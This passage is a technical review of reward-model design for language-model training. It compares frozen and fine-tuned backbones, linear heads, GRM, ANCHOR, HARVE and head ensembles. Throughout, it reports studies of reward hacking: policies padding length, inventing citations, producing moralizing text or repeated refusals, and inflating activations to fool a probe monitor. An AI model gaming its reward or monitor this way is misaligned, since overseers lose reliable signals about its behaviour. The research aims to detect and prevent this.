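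No study has properly tested the remedy of training the head first on reward models. Kutalev and Markoff used it but don't report accuracy on unfamiliar data with and without it. Burns and colleagues saw no benefit, but they didn't start from randomly initialized heads.

Kutalev and Markoff show that a trained reward model can transfer badly. They trained one on answers from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and various Llama and Mistral models, then tested it on answers from their own language model. It agreed with human annotators on only 56% of pairs. They had no frozen head to compare it with, so it is unclear whether training distorted the features or the model learned the wrong preferences from its data.

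### Training the backbone while keeping it able to write

Developers don't have to choose between freezing the features and letting them move freely. Yang and colleagues keep the language model's original output layer next to the new reward head, with both reading the same hidden states. Their method, GRM (Generalizable Reward Model), minimizes

(1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_text

where L_reward is the Bradley–Terry loss and L_text rewards the network for still being able to write. The version they settled on uses

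L_text = −log σ(β log π(y⁺ | x))

where π(y⁺ | x) is the probability that the network gives the preferred answer and β is 0.1. The weight α is only 0.01, or 0.001 with a linear reward head. Two other versions of L_text, based on direct preference optimization (DPO), also train the network to give the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. They did about as well with 400,000 pairs and mostly worse with 40,000.

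GRM beat the conventional LoRA reward model on every test and at every size of training set. The table shows accuracies for gemma-2B-it, without and then with the text-generation loss:

| Training pairs | Unified-Feedback (in-distribution) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 66.1% → 69.0% | 65.1% → 71.9% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| 40,000 | 68.8% → 71.5% | 70.3% → 78.7% | 69.1% → 73.0% |
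| 400,000 | 72.1% → 73.2% | 73.4% → 79.8% | 71.2% → 73.4% |

With 8,000 pairs, GRM also beat the frozen head on HHH-Alignment, 71.9% to 68.8%. The one apparent advantage of freezing therefore disappears when the fine-tuning is more careful.

The gains on HHH-Alignment are large but uncertain because the benchmark has only 221 comparisons. The 6.4-point gain with 400,000 training pairs is about 1.6 standard errors if the two models' errors are independent. An average of three conventional reward models scored 76.8% on HHH-Alignment and 73.7% on MT-Bench, where it slightly beat GRM. Part of GRM's gain may therefore come from less overfitting in general, not specifically from preserved features.

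The models in the table differ in their heads as well, because GRM's default head is nonlinear and the baseline's is linear. On RewardBench, Yang and colleagues also tested GRM with a linear head, which makes for a cleaner comparison:

| Backbone and training pairs | Conventional | GRM, linear head |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-2B-it, 40,000 | 64.5% | 69.5% |
| gemma-2B-it, 400,000 | 68.2% | 71.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, 40,000 | 68.2% | 78.3% |
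| Mistral-7B-Instruct, 400,000 | 76.3% | 79.5% |

The 10-point gain for Mistral with 40,000 pairs is probably inflated. Most of it comes from the reasoning category, where the conventional model scored 57.9%. That score ranged from 43.6% to 79.7% with small changes to the conventional loss, so a single run is weak evidence. A gain of three to five points seems a safer estimate.

Full fine-tuning also benefits from the text-generation loss. Yang and colleagues used it to train every weight of a Llama 3 8B model on the same data as the reward model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone. Their model averaged 87.0% over RewardBench's four main categories, compared with 84.7% for the earlier reward model, and scored 92.3% on reasoning, compared with 86.4%.

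They also tested whether GRM picks better answers when the answers come from a language model and not from a dataset. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback stood in for human judges. It labeled 20,000 pairs, and each competing reward model learned from those labels. In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers per prompt, the answers chosen by the 7-billion-parameter GRM reached an average judge's score of 1.5, and those chosen by the conventional model only 0.5. (The scores start from zero at n = 1.)

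In reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the conventional reward models' scores kept rising while the judge's scores soon began to fall, which is reward hacking. With GRM, both rose together. When Yang and colleagues reversed 25% of the training labels, the judge's score with GRM still peaked above 1.0 and fell little afterwards. The judge is a reward model trained on related data, so these results show agreement with that model and not directly with people.

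### Penalizing drift from a frozen copy

A more direct way to limit distortion is to measure how far the features have moved and charge for it. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, do this with a method called ANCHOR. During training they run each answer through the reward model and through a frozen copy of the original network, and add to the preference loss

λ × the average squared difference between the two sets of hidden states

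taken over the answer's tokens in the last layer, with λ = 0.0001. The extra pass lengthens training by about 14%. They discard the copy afterwards, so scoring takes no longer than usual.

The penalty uses only training texts, but it can also help on others. In the earlier example, the loss becomes (4 − vb₁)² + λ(b₁ − 1)². Every combination with v · b₁ = 4 fits the training answer, but only v = 4 and b₁ = 1 also makes the penalty zero. Even with a tiny λ, training eventually reaches that solution, which also scores the unfamiliar answer correctly. A real network doesn't start with the ideal features, so the penalty has to be weak enough to allow useful changes.

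Le and colleagues study weak-to-strong training of reward models. They train a small teacher on half of a dataset's original labels, use it to label the other half, and train a larger student on those new labels with LoRA. They then test the student, without further training, on other datasets about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness.

Preference datasets differ in answer length and difficulty. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. Some datasets are harder even for a head trained on them. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, linear probes reach about 75–80% on Nectar and 58–62% on HH-RLHF. A lower score on a new dataset therefore does not by itself indicate poor transfer.

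The table shows the setting that Le and colleagues examined most closely, with Llama 3.2 1B teaching Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer3:

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 (in-distribution) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 1B | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, ordinary training | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, LoRA rank 8 instead of 16 | 75.5% | 55.8% | 70.0% |
| Student, early stopping | 76.5% | 56.8% | 70.2% |
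| Student, penalty on changes to the weights | 76.7% | 57.1% | 72.9% |
| Student, ANCHOR | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| 8B model trained on the original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

Every restriction on training helped on the two unfamiliar datasets, and all but the lower LoRA rank also helped on the third. ANCHOR did best on two of the three. It also improved steadily as the penalty weakened, from 58.2% on Anthropic Helpful with λ = 0.01 to 60.1% and then 61.2% with λ = 0.0001. An extremely strong penalty would amount to freezing the backbone, so this trend gives some reason to think that a linear head on a frozen backbone would do worse than a lightly anchored model. Le and colleagues didn't test this.

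The average gains are much smaller. Across all datasets and two model families, ANCHOR raised accuracy over ordinary training by 1.1 points on the 12 in-distribution tests and by 0.9 points on the 24 tests with unfamiliar datasets. If ANCHOR mainly protected features needed for other data, the gain should be larger on the unfamiliar datasets.

On unfamiliar datasets, a strong model trained on the original labels scored 5.2 points lower, on average, than one trained on the target dataset. Learning from the weak teacher's labels lowered the score by another 1.15 points with ordinary training and 0.23 with ANCHOR. ANCHOR thus recovered most of the loss caused by the weak teacher's labels, but that was a small share of the total loss. Le and colleagues report no anchored model trained on the original labels, so it is unknown whether anchoring would reduce the 5.2-point loss.

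They also tested whether the anchored features hold more information about preferences. They froze the trained students, fitted a new linear probe to each with HelpSteer3's original labels, and compared the probes:

| Backbone under the new probe | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary student | 71.07% | 55.06% | 69.33% |
| ANCHOR student | 75.19% | 59.95% | 70.25% |
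| Difference | 4.12 | 4.89 | 0.92 |

With 2,332 test pairs, the gain on Anthropic Helpful is too large to be sampling error, but the gain on UltraFeedback could easily be. However, both probes scored lower on HelpSteer3 than the students' original heads despite learning from better labels, so the probes may have been poorly fitted. A probe on the untouched Llama model would have been more informative, because a lower score than ANCHOR's probe would mean that training had improved the features, while an equal score would mean that the penalty had only prevented damage.

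ANCHOR did worse than ordinary training on about a quarter of the transfers. The most persistent failure was Qwen3-8B trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, where ANCHOR scored 56.8% while the ordinarily trained student and the teacher both scored 59.4%. Neither stronger penalties nor anchoring the middle layers fixed this. Le and colleagues suspect that the two datasets reflect different preferences, a mismatch that no method of preserving features could fix.

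### Changes of style, wording and difficulty

Linear heads also do fairly well on benchmarks made from new prompts. At 8 billion parameters, ProbeRM, with its reward-trained backbone, beat the conventional reward model OffsetBias by 4.7 points on RewardBench 2 and by 1.7 points on RM-Bench, even though OffsetBias was trained on data chosen to reduce biases such as a preference for longer responses.

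Fewer results are available for unadapted backbones. Wang and colleagues report only a mean over four benchmarks for ProbeRM's heads on unadapted Qwen3. At 8 billion parameters that mean is 66.0%, compared with 64.7% for the best of the four conventional or attribute-based reward models they include. This is the best evidence that a frozen pretrained backbone can work well on unfamiliar prompts. But those four models date from 2024 and use older backbones. ProbeRM's heads were also trained on scores from much stronger language models, so the result doesn't show that a head trained on ordinary human comparisons would do as well.

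The mean also obscures results on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, which matter most for style because they set a plain correct answer against a more elaborate wrong one. Wang and colleagues give no separate score for these comparisons, even for the full method. Going from 4 to 8 billion parameters raised ProbeRM's overall RM-Bench score by only 0.04 points, compared with 3.87 on JudgeBench. Nobody appears to have published results on the hard comparisons for both a frozen pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one trained on the same pairs.

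The published results on reworded inputs also don't cover linear heads on frozen models. *reWordBench* (2025) transforms examples from RewardBench, for instance by paraphrasing them, and measures how much accuracy reward models lose. Small and large models lost similar amounts, whether they returned a score or wrote out a judgment. Of seven models, the score-based one that did best on the original examples lost that lead after 18 of 28 transformations. Training a reward model to be robust to paraphrases also made it more robust to other changes.

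Freezing gives no automatic protection here, because rewording changes a frozen model's hidden states too. If it shifts the states of the preferred and rejected answers by δ⁺ and δ⁻, a linear head's score difference becomes

w · (h⁺ − h⁻) + w · (δ⁺ − δ⁻)

and the ranking flips whenever the second term is negative and larger in size than the original margin. A head with a small margin on most pairs, as one would expect at 60–65% accuracy, could be quite fragile. Measuring this would take only one more pass of the reworded answers through the backbone.

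## Which approach holds up when responses are optimized against the reward

Preference accuracy measures a reward model on a fixed set of responses. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning use the reward model's scores to select or reinforce responses. This favors responses that the reward model overrates over ones it underrates, so its errors accumulate in the output instead of averaging out.

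The evidence on which approach holds up better under optimization is indirect. None of the studies covered here trains language models against two reward models that start from the same backbone, use the same training pairs, and differ only in whether the backbone was frozen or fine-tuned.

### How selection exploits a linear score

A linear head computes the reward as r = w · h, so the highest-scoring response is the one whose hidden state h lies farthest along the weight vector w, even if another response is better. Optimizing against this reward improves quality only to the extent that higher scores go with better responses.

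Suppose that a language model's responses to one prompt have scores and true qualities that follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The reward model then ranks a share

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

of pairs correctly. An accuracy of 65% corresponds to ρ = 0.45, and 72% to ρ = 0.64. The top-scoring response out of 100 has a score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and its expected quality is ρ times as far above the mean. That is a gain of 1.1 standard deviations at 65% accuracy and 1.6 at 72%. (These accuracies are measured against true quality. Accuracies against noisy labels are lower.)

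In this idealized case, quality keeps rising under harder optimization, though more slowly than the score. Reward hacking can occur only if the relation between quality and score changes as responses become more extreme. Suppose quality is c + ℓ − ℓ²/4, where c measures correctness and ℓ is the length in hundreds of words. If the training pairs contain only answers of up to 100 words, the longer answers in them are better, and a linear head learns a positive weight for ℓ. But quality peaks at 200 words, and at 600 words the length terms come to 6 − 9 = −3. The linear score is still rising there, and adding words is easier than getting the answer right.

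A head on a frozen backbone should learn fewer of the biases in preference labels, such as the crowdworkers' liking for replies with broken web links, because it can't build new features to predict them. But an optimizer tends to find answers that only look good, such as a confident answer with an invented citation. If the frozen hidden state doesn't separate real support from invented support, the head can't either. A fully fine-tuned model might learn to, given enough preference pairs that show the difference.

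Freezing the backbone has a limited advantage because the pretrained features still offer many shortcuts for the head to learn. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* trained a linear head on a frozen backbone to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images. The two kinds of caption differ in length and style as well as in accuracy. The head scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and in every best-of-n test it picked captions with more invented content.

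### Hidden-state norms

A linear score depends on the length of the hidden-state vector (its norm) as well as its direction:

w · h = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and h. At a given angle, doubling the norm doubles the score. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, identify widely spread norms as the main reason that reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss generalize poorly. They call the problem over-optimization, but they mean that a reward model overfits. Its accuracy keeps rising on data like its training set and falls when the prompts, the models that wrote the responses, or both are new.

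The norms could spread because the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling slightly as h⁺ moves farther along w, even when a pair is already in the right order, and fine-tuning can move h⁺ this way by making some hidden states longer. Hong and colleagues counter this by penalizing any batch of training responses whose scores don't add up to roughly zero, which discourages extreme scores. On RM-Bench, their regularized reward models were more than 5% more accurate than models trained with the plain loss. When they used 8-billion-parameter reward models in reinforcement learning, regularization made the resulting language model's answers 40% shorter and raised its win rate by 7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chatbot answers. This suggests that the language model had less success at earning reward through length.

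One untested argument for freezing the backbone is that training can then change the head's weight vector w but not the norms of the hidden states. Doubling w doubles every score and leaves every ranking unchanged, whereas stretching some hidden states more than others can change which response scores highest. But a frozen backbone may still produce a hidden state with an unusually large norm for an unusual response, and an optimizer could find such responses.

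### Removing hacking directions from the head

A developer who discovers a hack can also repair the head without changing the backbone. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) first introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs covering 13 patterns of reward hacking. For the eight patterns that concern law, policy and compliance, GPT-5-mini rewrote good answers to introduce one flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat, while keeping the length and structure. The other five patterns come from an existing benchmark and include off-topic answers and polished but wrong ones.

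Eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, but some did far worse on individual patterns. A 3-billion-parameter GRM model, from the family that uses Yang and colleagues' text-generation loss, preferred the good response in only 21% of pairs where the bad response had lost its caveats.

For each reward model, Liu and colleagues selected the three or four professional patterns on which it did worst. They then took the training pairs in which the hacked response had scored higher, averaged the differences h_hacked − h_good for each pattern, and scaled each average to length 1. Together, these directions span a small subspace. If P projects onto it, the edited head is

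w_new = w − αPw

With one hacking direction v, Pw is (w · v)v. For the toy head w = (0.5, −1, 2) and v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), w · v is 1.9. Subtracting all of Pw from w (α = 1) gives w_new = (−0.64, −1, 0.48), which is perpendicular to v, so moving a response along v no longer changes its score. The edit needs no gradient descent and only about 20 training pairs per pattern.

As a comparison, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models on the same hacking pairs mixed with three or five times as many ordinary preference pairs. They report that HARVE raised accuracy on the targeted patterns by 21.1 points over the original models and by 13.7 points over the stronger fine-tuning baseline. Simple averages of their results for the eight models give somewhat larger gains:

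| Version | Targeted patterns | Other patterns | RM-Bench, hard comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward models | 62.3% | 79.9% | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuned, five ordinary pairs per hacking pair | 69.6% | 82.1% | 57.0% |
| HARVE | 86.2% | 80.9% | 61.7% |

On the patterns that HARVE didn't target, fine-tuning did better for five of the eight models. The fine-tuned models trained on fewer than a thousand pairs in total, and some barely changed, so longer training might have narrowed the gap on the targeted patterns. On RM-Bench, one model based on Mistral-7B gained 21 points, but the median gain was under 4.

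Like ArmoRM, HARVE is evidence for fine-tuning the backbone first and then freezing it. The reward-trained backbones already separated most of the good responses from the hacked ones, but the original heads used that information badly.

The benchmark uses fixed pairs, so these results don't show how an edited head would perform against an optimizer. Liu and colleagues chose α on separate validation pairs, and all eight values fell between 1.10 and 2.50. When α is above 1, the edit overshoots, and a response loses points for moving in a hacking direction. A head that penalizes missing caveats in this way might reward needless ones, which a language model could easily learn to add. The edit also removes at most four of the hundreds or thousands of directions in the space.

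### Several heads on one backbone

Another defense is to train an ensemble of several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. Worst-case scoring uses the lowest score in the ensemble, and uncertainty-weighted scoring subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average. In the experiments of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), where another reward model stood in for human judgment, ensembles almost always beat a single model. Neither method led to over-optimization in best-of-n sampling, even with 12,500 answers per prompt. In reinforcement learning, preventing over-optimization also required a small penalty on how far the language model moved from its starting point.

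Whole reward models are expensive to train and run, so it is tempting to put several linear heads on one backbone. With 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, ten heads need only 40,960 weights. But all of them read the same hidden states. Head k's score difference between two responses a and b is

wₖ · (h_a − h_b)

If the backbone produces nearly the same hidden state for a true answer and a convincing false one, every head gives the two answers nearly the same score. Neither worst-case nor uncertainty-weighted scoring detects the problem, because the heads don't disagree. Models with separate backbones might at least make different mistakes.

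A second reason linear heads on a frozen backbone tend to agree is that their loss is convex, so heads trained on the same pairs with the same ordinary penalty come out identical. To get useful disagreement, a developer can start each head from different random weights w̃ₖ and penalize its distance from them, ‖wₖ − w̃ₖ‖². The preference loss is flat along any direction that the training pairs don't cover, so each head keeps its random starting weight there, and the heads disagree about responses that differ along those directions. Their disagreement can help detect a hidden state unlike those in the training data, but not a bad answer whose hidden state resembles them.

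Published comparisons of shared and separate backbones have produced conflicting results. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) reviews earlier work in which ensembles of LoRA models helped about as much as ensembles of whole models in best-of-n sampling, while ensembles of last layers helped little. Each LoRA model changes the hidden states differently, which would explain the difference. According to the same review, ensembles of separately pretrained models reduced reward hacking, but an optimizer could still exploit all the members at once. Separately pretrained models can evidently share errors, perhaps because they learn from similar text and the same preference labels.

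*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports a better result for shared backbones. In reinforcement learning with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, three linear heads on one backbone did about as well as three separate reward models, as judged by a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model. Both beat a single reward model. The experiment used only three ensemble members and one small model, so it is weak evidence that sharing a backbone does not hurt performance. It also did not compare frozen backbones with fine-tuned ones.

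Reward training of the shared backbone may matter even when each ensemble member has its own adapter. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024), LoRA did poorly on a backbone with no earlier reward training, so the researchers first fine-tuned the backbone on part of the preference data, then added separate LoRA matrices and heads.

### Using disagreement to choose what to ask

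Two papers from Google DeepMind use disagreement between heads to choose which pairs of responses to have judged. In both, a larger reward model simulates the human judges.

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) froze the entire backbone of Gemini Nano, a small language model, and trained ten nonlinear heads on top of it. Each head had two layers of 128 units and a penalty for moving away from its random starting weights. Gemini Nano generated 100 responses to each prompt. The best method picked two heads at random and had a simulated judge compare the responses they scored highest. The labels therefore tend to go to responses that are plausibly the best, although the method picks the second response at random if 30 tries don't produce a different top-scoring one. This method matched the results of 30,000 comparisons between randomly sampled responses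 with about a tenth as many labels.

In their final test, Dwaracherla and colleagues optimized responses against a reward model with a frozen backbone, using best-of-100 sampling. The chosen responses beat ordinary Gemini Nano responses more often as labels accumulated, according to a simulated judge with a larger, fully fine-tuned backbone. Every method's win rate then leveled off. The researchers attribute this to the reward model's limited capacity and expect tuning the backbone to help, but they didn't test that.

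In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) start their reward model from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and train its backbone and main head together on each new batch of choices. Another 100 heads estimate uncertainty, and the backbone is frozen only while those heads are being updated. The language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the simulated judge compares the two on which the 100 heads differ most.

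With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this system matched a conventional one trained on 200,000. The conventional system collected all its comparisons from the starting model, while the new one collected them from the current model and updated both the language model and the reward model after each batch. The tenfold reduction in data therefore comes partly from fresh comparisons and partly from the uncertainty heads. Fresh comparisons could also limit reward hacking, because a new hack soon appears in them and the judge can reject it. Even a small head can learn from these rejections if the frozen features distinguish the hack from a good answer.

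### Accuracy on a benchmark and usefulness in training

Optimization changes which responses the reward model has to judge, so its accuracy on benchmark pairs may be a poor measure of its usefulness. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* demonstrates this for linear heads on frozen backbones. One head was trained on the quarter of the paper's altered captions whose changes were most detectable by CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and another on the quarter whose changes were least detectable. The heads learned different rewards, but their scores on the five core categories of Multimodal RewardBench, 59.7% and 60.3%, didn't reveal this. On another benchmark's questions about invented details, their scores differed by 6.4 points.

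The researchers then used heads to choose the best of 16 responses. On hard questions about images, a head on the 2-billion-parameter backbone chose answers that scored 3.6 points higher than those chosen by a head on the 8-billion-parameter one, although the larger model's head had higher core-category accuracy. On image captions, none of the heads trained on altered captions beat the generator's default caption, even though the 16 included much better captions.

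Training a new head on different pairs fixed the caption problem. The researchers used simple programs to label the generator's own responses as right or wrong, then trained the head on 3,462 pairs of these responses. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell by 5.1 points compared with the default captions, and by 4.1 points on a captioning task that the head had not trained on. The gain may not extend to other kinds of mistake, because the program that checked captions for absent objects also supplied the caption labels. The new head also scored only 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, below the two earlier heads' 66.9% and 68.2%.

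*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling. This doesn't conflict with the vision-language results, because the proof concerns accuracy on the responses being chosen from, while a benchmark measures accuracy on other models' responses.

For reinforcement learning, they prove that even perfect accuracy is not enough. Suppose a language model gives two responses to a prompt with equal probability, and a reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49. The push toward the better response is its probability times its advantage over the average score, or 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. With scores of 1 and 0, the ranking is the same but the push is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is 50 times as large. Razin and colleagues call the spread of scores over a language model's own responses the reward variance.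 They show that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

so a reward model that barely separates the responses the language model actually writes teaches slowly, however well it ranks them. Multiplying all scores by a constant would raise the variance too, so in the experiments they first put every reward model on a common scale.

They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They also made a version of ArmoRM that kept every ranking but compressed the differences between scores. The table shows three of the five mixtures and both versions of ArmoRM:

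| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on Pythia's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| ArmoRM, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass of reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's responses. The negative correlation partly reflects the compressed model, which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate but produce slow learning. Early in training, using one of the imperfect reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than using ArmoRM itself. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, because the true reward levels off sooner under an inaccurate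 reward model and can start to fall. Reward models that did well on UltraFeedback responses but poorly on Pythia's tended to cause reward hacking.

For a linear head, the reward variance on a prompt is wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states of the language model's responses. If a frozen backbone gives those responses hidden states that vary little along w, relative to the other text that sets the reward scale, the language model will learn slowly from the reward. Fine-tuning the backbone can increase this variance, and so can choosing a different w. Training the reward model on the language model's own responses, as Razin and colleagues did, should also help a head on a frozen backbone, because it points w toward differences among those responses.

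### A frozen copy or the policy's own hidden states

Reinforcement learning changes the language model, usually called the policy. A readout can take its input from a separate frozen copy of the original model or, like SWIFT, from the hidden states of the model that writes the response. With a frozen copy, the same text always gets the same score, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing something else. If the readout uses the policy's own hidden states, training can change the score even when the text stays the same.

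The difference matters most when training sends gradients through the readout, because the policy can then learn to produce hidden states that score well without writing better text. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), training through a probe increased the size of the policy's activations. It eventually pushed some tokens so far from the normal range that the training procedure excluded them, and a low measured loss no longer meant the problem had gone away. When the reward came from a frozen copy, the activation norms of a Llama model stayed within 3% of their original values.

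The frozen copy did not prevent reward hacking through the text of the responses. Its features stayed intact, but with longer training the answers turned into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which were rewarded because the readout rated them low in harmfulness.

A probe on the policy's own hidden states can lose accuracy as the policy trains, even if nobody optimizes against the probe. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, fitted a probe to a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model to read which item the prompt had paired with a given name. When they applied the same probe to versions of the model saved during reinforcement learning on code, its accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe to each version raised the final accuracy to 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. This probe read a fact from the prompt,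 not the quality of a response, so a reward head might lose more or less.

Another experiment suggests that much of the damage comes from a shift in the scores. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models on logic problems and sometimes rewarded unsupported claims, and ten of the models ended up claiming that nearly every statement could be derived. A probe fitted before this training still gave derivable statements higher scores than underivable ones in 92% to 99% of random pairs. But the scores of the underivable statements had risen so much that the probe's original cutoff misclassified 55% to 98% of them.

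Best-of-n sampling uses only the reward model's ranking of responses, so it could still work after such a shift, but a filter that rejects every response below a fixed score could not. However, Bottman and Oblomkov compared different problems, while a reward model has to rank answers to the same prompt, where the differences may be smaller and easier to disturb.

A developer who reads the policy's own hidden states should refit the head regularly on newly labeled responses, because those states drift as the policy trains. A separate frozen copy of the model doesn't drift, but it needs a second forward pass for every response, and avoiding that pass is the main advantage of reading the policy's own states.
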